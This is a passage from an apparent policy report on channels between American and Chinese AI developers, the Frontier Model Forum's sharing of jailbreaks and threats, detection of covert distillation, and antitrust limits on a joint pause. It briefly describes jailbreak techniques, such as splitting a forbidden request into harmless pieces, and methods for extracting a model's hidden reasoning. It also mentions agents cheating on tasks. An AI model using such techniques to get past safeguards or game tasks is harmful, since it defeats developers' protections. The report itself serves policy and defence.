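Ng could tell them what Chinese researchers were saying, but she could not commit a Chinese company, let alone the government. Beijing had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. At the September summit, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but neither government agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

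Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American executives of using safety to protect their hold on the market. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and was likely to be critical, but it noted that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. A fair-minded Chinese engineer could have made the same objection, and would want to see an American company slow down before asking his own managers to consider it.

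On the second question, OpenAI's staff could check what Ng said against public evidence. Concordia runs a public website that scores 47 frontier models for capability and safety across cyber, biological, chemical, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the site rates OpenAI and Anthropic as the safest developers, and tests by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI found their models the hardest to trick into misbehaving. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier to trick, and Chinese models were easier still. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic removes most of the difference between the American and Chinese averages. A model's safeguards are better evidence than a pledge of how much Chinese managers care about safety, but weak safeguards don't prove indifference, because the managers may be short of safety staff, as Seed's recruitment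 drive suggests.

### What an intermediary adds

Concordia AI has been explaining Chinese AI safety to foreigners since at least 2023, when Tse gave its first report on the subject to other guests at Britain's AI summit. Concordia says it briefed more than a dozen organisations on the report, including Google DeepMind, Brookings and the Frontier Model Forum, the American companies' safety body. It also brings foreign views to China. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes a forum it held in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, where Bengio discussed open-weight models and self-improving AI with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

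An intermediary like this can pass on a question that a company would hesitate to ask directly. If an OpenAI researcher wrote to Zhipu asking whether it would slow down, Zhipu might suspect a trick, and lawyers on both sides would want to see the letter. The researcher can instead ask Ng to raise the question in Beijing as something people in California are wondering about. Zhipu can then reply candidly, reply vaguely or say nothing, without turning anyone down.

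But a message loses information at each step. Ng can report that Chinese engineers are worried, but OpenAI cannot question those engineers or see their test results. Concordia also has an interest in showing that China is a serious partner on safety, because its work depends on people believing this. However, its risk website publishes scores that put Chinese companies behind, which an organisation that wanted only to flatter them would not do.

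Another weakness is that the same few people appear in several channels. Tse sits on the steering committee of the Singapore exchange, and two of his colleagues helped write its consensus. The committee also includes all four founders of IDAIS and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. People who meet this often can build trust that a single conference would not, but the overlap makes the channels less independent than they look. If Beijing stopped Concordia's staff from travelling, or Washington refused them visas, several channels would suffer at once.

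### Do the Chinese companies want a direct line?

The best available evidence of whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are willing to talk is what they do, which differs from company to company. Zhipu looks the most willing. It signed the Seoul commitments, and its chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing. Alibaba had an employee in Singapore, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu do not appear among the contributors. Such an absence is weak evidence, because the organisers may not have invited them or the right person may have been busy. But DeepSeek has now missed enough of these occasions that a lack of interest seems the more likely explanation.

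Chinese AI companies make some of their safety work public. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot's limits on the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their tasks. The companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so an American laboratory can download and test a Chinese model without asking permission. Chinese laboratories cannot do this with the best American models. A direct line would therefore give the Chinese companies more new information than the Americans, who would mainly want to hear about unreleased models and future plans.

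Open models can even make it unnecessary to ask a foreign lab for help. Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend against an attack by OpenAI's models, but the safeguards on the closed models blocked them. They fought off the attack with an open model from China instead, as Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council (Roytburg). They contained the accident without needing to speak to the Chinese company that made the model.

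### Why direct lines are so rare

Competitors find it hard to open their models to each other even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies have offices in the same city, and many of their employees know one another. If they only came close to an agreement on models that anyone can already use, a similar one between Anthropic and Moonshot is a long way off.

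American companies also see their Chinese rivals as a security problem. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese attempts at distillation. American agencies later accused several firms of the practice, including DeepSeek. An Anthropic employee who proposed a regular call with DeepSeek would have to explain to colleagues why the company should confide in a firm it was trying to keep out.

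Politicians would also ask about contact between American and Chinese AI companies. Maxwell reports that in November the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers were investigating such use. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Neither use requires exchanging secrets with the Chinese developer. If using a Chinese model can prompt a congressional inquiry, companies have good reason to fear that regular talks with a Chinese developer might draw scrutiny too.

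Chinese companies face pressure from their own government. Chan told the Brookings audience that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China" before people started talking. He meant official dialogue, but a company that depends on Beijing's goodwill would probably want the same signal before discussing its models with Americans. The September agreement to hold further government talks may have given companies that signal, at least for discussions about safety.

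There may be unreported channels. The first Geneva meeting stayed out of the press for about six months, and two researchers who once shared an office can message each other privately. Companies that did talk would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. But a contact between two friends ends when one of them changes jobs, and in an emergency their managers might not know it existed.

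## What does the Frontier Model Forum share among its members?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit through which six large American AI companies warn each other about their models' flaws and dangerous new abilities, and about attempts to attack the models. It has staff, lawyers and a signed agreement, so it doesn't depend on individual researchers staying in their jobs. No Chinese company belongs to it, and in April 2026 journalists reported that three members were using the Forum to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

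### Founders, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 to promote safety research and agree on good practice. They also called on other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF director's June 2026 testimony to Congress, listed the same six members.

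The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that its members fund it through fees and that their representatives sit on its board. So when the FMF reports that sharing has gone well, it is reporting on the companies that fund it.

### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. The FMF has not published the text but has described its contents several times. The FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that experts and lawyers from the companies worked on the agreement's scope over the previous year. The companies needed legal protection partly because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other.

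The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. If a tester at Google found that Gemini would answer a forbidden request split into harmless-looking pieces, Google could warn Anthropic so that it could test Claude for the same flaw. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models. A company might pass on the internet addresses of a group that had tried to get into its systems. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. For example, a company might share test results showing that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

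The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lets companies use the reports they receive for only nine purposes, including improving tests, safeguards, security monitoring and plans for incidents. Anthropic could use a warning from Google to repair Claude, but not in a sales pitch against Gemini. A company that learned a rival's model had a dangerous new ability also could not use the news to decide how fast to train its own next model. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because managers can't ignore what they know about how good a rival's model is when they make plans.

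### Following one report

The closest thing to an example that outsiders can follow predates the agreement. Anthropic's researchers published several jailbreaks they had found, and the FMF then helped notify their counterparts at the other companies, who could test the attacks on their own models and fix any weaknesses. The FMF handled OpenAI's reports on malicious users in the same way.

The FMF has not disclosed which companies were vulnerable, what they changed, or whether they learned of the vulnerabilities before the public did. Both examples began with work that the companies published themselves, so they don't show that a member has shared anything it would otherwise have kept secret.

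A company that receives a warning also has to decide how urgent it is. In November 2026 the FMF proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale of its own, which it was developing with outside partners. With a common scale, an engineer at Meta could tell from the score whether to start work that night or the following month. A Chinese company could also adopt the scale without joining the FMF.

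### What the FMF says it has achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either an honest researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the FMF called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete improvements across the member companies. A few weeks later Meserole told Congress that the FMF had established the sharing mechanism and had separately allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations.

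None of these accounts includes the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a member fixed after a warning. The FMF has a good reason to withhold some of this, since details of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But it could publish a yearly count of reports and the typical time to fix a flaw without helping them much. Outsiders cannot tell whether members use the channel often or mostly forward what they were about to publish anyway, or whether all six contribute. Each company has some incentive to share little, because it receives the other five companies' warnings even if it sends none.

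The FMF keeps this voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which the law or a regulator requires a company to notify the authorities after something goes wrong. It takes no part in compulsory reporting. It also advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less with each other. That is probably true, but the advice also benefits companies that want to disclose less to regulators.

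In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, as Tom's Hardware reported, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar arrangements. Government testers may therefore learn what a new model can do before the developer's FMF partners know it exists.

### Would members hear about automated research?

Suppose that the Californian company with the rumoured system belongs to the FMF, and that its unreleased model really does most of the company's research. Whether this is a capability of concern depends on which of the FMF's descriptions one reads. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives "model autonomy" as an example, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and a model that runs a research programme is autonomous. The announcement of the agreement even mentioned sharing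 information about "capability advances". At least one member, Anthropic, treats the automation of AI research as a safety matter, since its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for it.

But the Frontier Model Forum's slides for a government workshop in May 2026 give only weapons and advanced cyber capabilities as examples. The Forum's list of publications up to the end of July includes several titles on biology and cybersecurity and none on automated AI research. The wording seems to allow a member to report a jump in research ability, but the Forum has focused on other dangers.

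Even if the category applies, the company would not have to share anything, because the agreement is voluntary. The FMF's public descriptions contain no deadline and no level of ability at which a member is expected to share information. The company could share a method for measuring how much research a model can do alone while giving up little of its advantage. If it also disclosed that its own model had passed the test, Google and Meta would know that they were behind. Explaining how it built the system would let them catch up. If it wanted to look cooperative, it could share the method now and the result on the day it released the model.

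Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can discuss jailbreaks much more easily than research breakthroughs. When Anthropic warns OpenAI of a jailbreak, OpenAI's model becomes safer and Anthropic loses almost nothing. A research breakthrough is valuable largely because competitors don't have it, and the FMF's members are one another's closest competitors.

They might also disagree about whether there was a jump to report. Many people treated Anthropic's Mythos as a shock in April, but Meserole told Congress that it was in line with long-term trends. His main evidence was a forecast from early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of the year and Mythos scored 93%, so on average the forecast was good. But within a few months the share of failed tasks had fallen from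 about 20% to 7%, a drop of nearly two thirds. A manager at a rival company would have wanted to hear about that in advance, whether or not it was on trend. Meserole also cited other evidence for a steady rise in the ability to find software flaws. He conceded that policymakers knew little about where cyber capabilities were heading, and recommended using existing channels, including the FMF's, to keep them better informed.

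### Catching Chinese distillers

AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about outsiders who do it covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms. They particularly want the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, which companies usually hide from users. They might ask the model to show its reasoning on hard science problems. If that fails, they can submit their own reasoning for the model to correct, or have the model grade answers and explain the grades. They collect the replies in bulk and train their own model on them.

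The FMF presents this as a safety problem because the copy picks up the original's abilities but little of its safety training. It also admits that detection is hard, since all of these techniques also have ordinary uses.

Pooling information can help with that. Suppose, for illustration, that one heavy user in 1,000 is a distiller, and that a company's detector flags 90% of distillers and 1% of honest users. The chance that a flagged user really is a distiller is

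(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999),

or about 8%. If a second company with an equally good detector has flagged the same user, and the two detectors make independent mistakes, the chance rises to about 89%. Real detectors would gain less. A university group that sends thousands of test questions to both companies would probably look suspicious to both. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, noted that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor, so companies that share lists of suspects could end up blocking legitimate work.

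The FMF's February 2026 paper on distillation does not mention China. However, two FMF members, OpenAI and Anthropic, have identified the Chinese company DeepSeek as a distiller, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a case for government action by the think tank IAPS. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, wrongly presented this news as an announcement by the companies.

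Bloomberg's story is also the best evidence, outside the FMF's own progress reports, that members share anything valuable through its channel. It suggests that they share readily when they have a common enemy and a commercial reason to do so.

By June, Meserole was warning Congress that "foreign rivals" could use distillation to speed up their own AI, which hackers linked to their governments could then use against the United States. A footnote mentioned the accusations against DeepSeek. In China the cooperation looked like a form of trade war, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the three companies as joining forces to curb Chinese competitors. Anthropic had made that interpretation more plausible by pointing out that large-scale distillation needs a lot of computing power, which IAPS took as an argument for export controls on chips.

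### Could a Chinese company join?

The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* do not exclude companies by nationality. An applicant must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A frontier model here means one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company some months behind the leaders can still qualify. DeepSeek almost certainly would qualify, given how far Chinese models had closed the gap by September.

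The safety criteria are harder to meet. An applicant must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, support outside research and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. All six members have published such frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Zhipu could cite its staged release of GLM-5.3, though it would have to explain why it was slow to publish the limits it promised in Seoul. DeepSeek would have a weaker case. It received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but so did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. None of the three is a member, and a strict safety test would exclude all three without any rule about China.

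One argument for including Chinese developers is that it would serve the FMF's own purpose. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so defending five models well does little good if a sixth gives the answer. The FMF shares its warnings with companies that already have some of the best safeguards, but not with the Chinese companies whose models are easier to trick. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards, however well the developer repaired them. For those models, help with testing before release would do more good than a list of jailbreaks.

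But a Chinese member would also see what the others use to catch Chinese distillers. If Moonshot had belonged to the FMF in April, it could have read which patterns of use revealed a distiller, and it would have had a seat on the board. Withholding information about distillation would not solve the problem, because a jailbreak that makes Claude reveal its hidden reasoning is both a vulnerability that Anthropic's partners need to know about and what a distiller is looking for. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also raises the concern that capabilities extracted by Chinese laboratories will reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. An American company that shared technical details would also have to consider export rules.

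If a seventh company were admitted, the six current members might well share less with everyone. The FMF says that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear it will hurt them competitively or legally. All seven companies could then receive fewer warnings than the six do now.

Admitting a Zhipu researcher as an observer would avoid some of these problems, because they could attend workshops on how to test for dangerous biological knowledge without receiving confidential reports. The FMF has said since February that it intends to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, and it has not publicly limited this to American companies. But given its director's testimony about foreign rivals, xAI or Mistral seems a much more likely choice than Zhipu.

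A sister body would keep the two sides further apart. Chinese companies would report to their own organisation, perhaps built on one of China's existing industry bodies, and its staff would exchange selected warnings with the FMF's. Each side could remove anything sensitive before sharing a warning, but the checks would take time, which matters when attackers are already using a flaw. American officials would probably suspect the Chinese body of passing what it received to the state, and Chinese officials might suspect the same of the FMF, whose members let the Commerce Department test their models.

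### Who could carry the message

Concordia AI is an obvious candidate, since it already has contacts with the FMF. But it is based in Beijing, and an American company would hesitate to give it a working jailbreak. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, has experience getting Chinese and Western experts to agree on a text. It published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), joint guidance on writing the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Hu Naying of CAICT was a co-author. Guidance like this contains no secrets, so it doesn't show that the Safe AI Forum could handle dangerous ones. Singapore's government could probably protect confidential material better than either organisation, and it has already hosted staff from both countries' companies.

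A simpler arrangement may work for jailbreaks, with the go-between finding the flaws itself. FAR.AI, which has already tested models from both countries, could send the same warning to Anthropic and Moonshot on the same day. No American company would have to give a rival anything, and the warning would contain nothing about how either company trains its models. FAR.AI would still have to make sure that an attack it sent to Moonshot could not be used to distil Claude, and it would need a contact at each company. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), written by FAR.AI's chief executive and a colleague from another research organisation, argues that people who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the developers. A Chinese company could fix its part of that problem by publishing an address for such reports and promising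 not to sue the people who use it.

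## When does competition law stop AI companies from talking?

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) allows rival companies to discuss most safety research, and it is only a small obstacle to warning each other about a jailbreak. The legal risk grows when companies tell each other what they will sell and when. It is greatest when they agree to hold something back, which makes the law a serious obstacle to a joint pause in training.

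### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so it applies only to agreements. An AI company can decide on its own to stop training for as long as it likes, even if its customers suffer, but it may be breaking the law if it stops because a competitor has promised to stop too. The promise does not have to be in writing, since a jury can infer an agreement from phone calls followed by matching behaviour.

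Judges have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is illegal. Under the rule of reason, they weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price fixing, without asking why the companies made them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that limits on output usually fall under the per se rule. A joint pause looks very much like such a limit, because the companies agree not to develop or release products for a time. If a court applied the per se rule, proving that the pause had prevented a disaster would not help the companies.

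Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court repeated that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it used the rule of reason for college football because teams must agree on some things to play at all. It still struck down the limit on televised games. AI companies would find it hard to claim the same exception, since they can build their products without agreeing on anything.

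The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making much the same argument, that competing on speed endangers the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers can hardly count on that.

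Losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal pause made the subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $240 million, so the companies would owe $720 million. State attorneys general can also bring their own cases, even if federal officials don't object to the pause.

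### When is an exchange of information illegal?

Companies can break competition law without agreeing to restrict anything, because an arrangement to exchange information is itself an agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, what they were charging particular customers. Although they had not agreed to charge the same prices, the Supreme Court found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market and the exchange helped to keep prices steady. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said such exchanges are not automatically illegal, since they can also make a market work better. Judges have to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

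Lower courts have applied this reasoning to subjects other than prices. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had shared salary data through a consultant. The judges worried more about data that was current, detailed rather than averaged, or kept from the public. The first test in *Gypsum* counts against AI companies because only a handful of them work at the frontier, so whether their exchanges are legally safe depends on what they share.

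### The guidance that disappeared

From 2000 until December 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained how they would judge joint projects. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the agencies considered the guidelines out of date and based on old policy statements. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

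With the guidelines gone, AI companies mainly lost a written account of how officials reason, which a lawyer could show to a nervous executive. The guidelines' "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the leading AI companies would almost certainly have exceeded that. A second zone covered joint research, but only if at least three comparable research efforts existed outside the collaboration. In the first half of 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to cover AI safety. In mid-November antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance.

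Two statutes offer partial protection. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the damages in the example above from $720 million to $240 million if the Act applied. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not have protected the pause that led to those damages.

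The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators of cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in applying this wording to safety research but would prefer Congress to mention AI explicitly. The act lapsed in October 2025, and that November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. Felstead described the exemption as in place in March 2026, but a company that relies on it has to keep checking whether Congress has renewed it. Companies also have some reassurance from a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said they did not expect antitrust law to obstruct properly designed sharing about cyber threats.

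### Europe and China

A channel between labs in California and Beijing may have to comply with American, European and Chinese competition law, because all three cover agreements made abroad that affect the home market. Chinese developers already compete for American customers such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen, so an American court could well examine what they promise their rivals.

The European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough, and a company that merely listens while a rival describes its plans can be liable unless it objects. Companies also cannot ask for a waiver. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards among competitors covers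 sustainability. Europe is a little more flexible than this suggests, because the European Commission can still send informal guidance letters on new questions and looks favourably on joint research between companies with complementary skills.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies more explicitly than the Sherman Act to an agreement to pause development, because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology or products. It allows exceptions for joint research, common standards and public interests such as disaster relief. For most of these, the companies must show that the agreement does not seriously restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits. A Chinese company would probably ask officials before relying on an exception, for the same reason that it would want approval before talking to Americans at all.

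A Chinese company might also tell an American court that its government had ordered it to cooperate. Chinese makers of vitamin C tried this defence after American buyers sued them in 2005 for fixing export prices. A jury ordered the companies to pay about $147 million, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. If Beijing alone ordered a joint pause, an American partner could not use that defence.

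### Four phone calls

Suppose that a researcher at the Californian company with the rumoured system phones a competitor four times in one week.

On Monday she describes a prompt that gets past her own model's safeguards and will probably get past the competitor's. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little to object to, because the competitor can now improve its product and neither company has given up any freedom to compete. She should leave out the date the repaired model will go on sale, which the competitor doesn't need. If the flaw lets an attacker break into computer systems, the cyber-threat act may also protect her.

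Suppose an employee of one AI company tells a competitor that her company's unreleased model can break into a corporate network without help. The competitor has good reason to want this information, since its own next model may soon be able to do the same. But it also learns what a rival is about to sell, and might drop a product or change its plans in response. To lower the risk, she could describe the test and the level of danger without giving the score or naming the product, and speak only to safety staff who have no say over prices or releases. However, the competitor would need the missing details to judge how far behind it is.

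Wednesday's call is about the date on which her company will release the model, which has little to do with how to make a model safe. If the competitor then moves its own launch by a month, a jury might conclude that the two companies were dividing release dates between them. She may have an honest reason for calling, such as giving people time to repair vulnerable software before a powerful hacking model comes out. In that case she should warn everyone who has to make repairs, or her company could publish the date so that customers know as much as the competitor does.

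On Thursday she says that her company is ready to pause training if the competitor does the same, which is an offer to restrict output. The offer alone doesn't violate Section 1, which requires an agreement, but the competitor could accept it in very few words. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to a lawsuit. In 1982 the president of American Airlines phoned the head of Braniff, a rival airline, and proposed that both raise their fares by 20%. Braniff's chief had taped the call, and the Justice Department sued American for attempted monopolisation. The FTC can also challenge an invitation to collude under its own statute.

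The researcher would face the same American rules if the competitor were in Beijing, with export law to consider as well.

### What the usual safeguards can do

Companies usually begin by having a lawyer attend their meetings, though a lawyer's presence does not make an illegal agreement legal. The lawyer can approve an agenda, stop the conversation if it moves from jailbreaks to launch plans, and keep a record that helps if someone later alleges a conspiracy.

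Sharing averages is safer than sharing individual figures, but only if enough companies take part. If two laboratories publish their average score on a dangerous test, each can work out the other's score. But if five of six laboratories score 40 and the sixth scores 90, the average is 48.3. A laboratory that scored 40 can calculate that the other five average 50, but it cannot tell whether one of them is far ahead or all of them are slightly ahead. Averaging therefore hides who has made a breakthrough, and may hide whether there has been one at all, so it would be of limited use to a laboratory in Beijing worried about one Californian company.

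A neutral third party can collect reports, remove commercial details and pass on only what the recipients need for safety. The Frontier Model Forum does something like this under its information-sharing agreement. But courts still look at what reaches the competitors. In *Todd v. Exxon*, the judges allowed the case to proceed even though the oil companies had used a consultant. If an intermediary collects promises to pause and tells each company that the others have promised too, a court may treat the companies as having agreed with one another.

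Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In July 2020 the department used such a letter to clear six drug companies to share information about their capacity to manufacture antibody treatments for Covid-19. A similar letter could let AI companies share information about jailbreaks or methods for testing a model's cyber skills. But they would need to have the letter before an emergency, and it would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

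### Can companies design a lawful pause?

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. They would investigate the danger and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

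Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop work, perhaps under public pressure, because the companies haven't agreed on anything, and high if they sign a contract to stop together. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend than a joint contract. But a failed test at one company would stop work at another, so a judge could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the companies.

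The terms that would make rivals trust a pause would also help a plaintiff prove a conspiracy. A company will stop more readily if it has a firm promise from its competitors, prompt notice of failed tests, a way to check that others have stopped, and penalties for cheating. Each of these is evidence of an agreement and its terms, so a lawyer would advise against the kind of agreement that would most easily assure a company that its rivals will also pause.

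An older promise in OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance, and OpenAI expects to settle the details case by case. Felstead thinks a court might regard the result as an agreement to restrict output. He also doubts that OpenAI will ever keep the promise, because the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be. This is one of the few public commitments by a frontier developer about what it would do after a rival's breakthrough, and it is hard to act on partly because a serious attempt might be illegal.

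### The dispute of September 2026

Dario Amodei set out three steps in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and later summarised them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety. Anthropic promised to take the first step without waiting for anyone else, and offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

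Amodei saw that the second step could cause legal trouble. He wrote that the government need not take part in safety conversations between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of those conversations. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also publicly supported Amodei.

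Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about AI safety for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason for this limit.

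Altman and Amodei may have disagreed less than it appeared, because they were answering different questions. Two companies that each admit evaluators and publish the results face little legal risk under section 1, as long as each remains free to change its mind. Using common tests is also fairly safe. The risk was much greater if the three companies were discussing how fast to train their next models. It is also much greater for OpenAI's later proposal, made in November, for shared limits on how capable AI may become.

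On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that subscribers would get less for their money. As evidence, they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories wrote of the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

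The plaintiffs have drawn the line in roughly the right place, but their evidence of an agreement looks thin. Executives can praise an essay without promising each other anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The companies also kept releasing models, as *Global Times* complained, which makes it harder to claim that they had slowed down. The private talks that Lehane disclosed could matter more than the essay. If the plaintiffs get to demand documents, they will want to know whether anyone in those talks mentioned the pace of training.

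### Who wants an exemption?

The request for a waiver drew criticism in Washington. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson's personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulations at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

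The companies seem to have persisted, and by October they had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This request went considerably further than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay, which helps explain the administration's hostility. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

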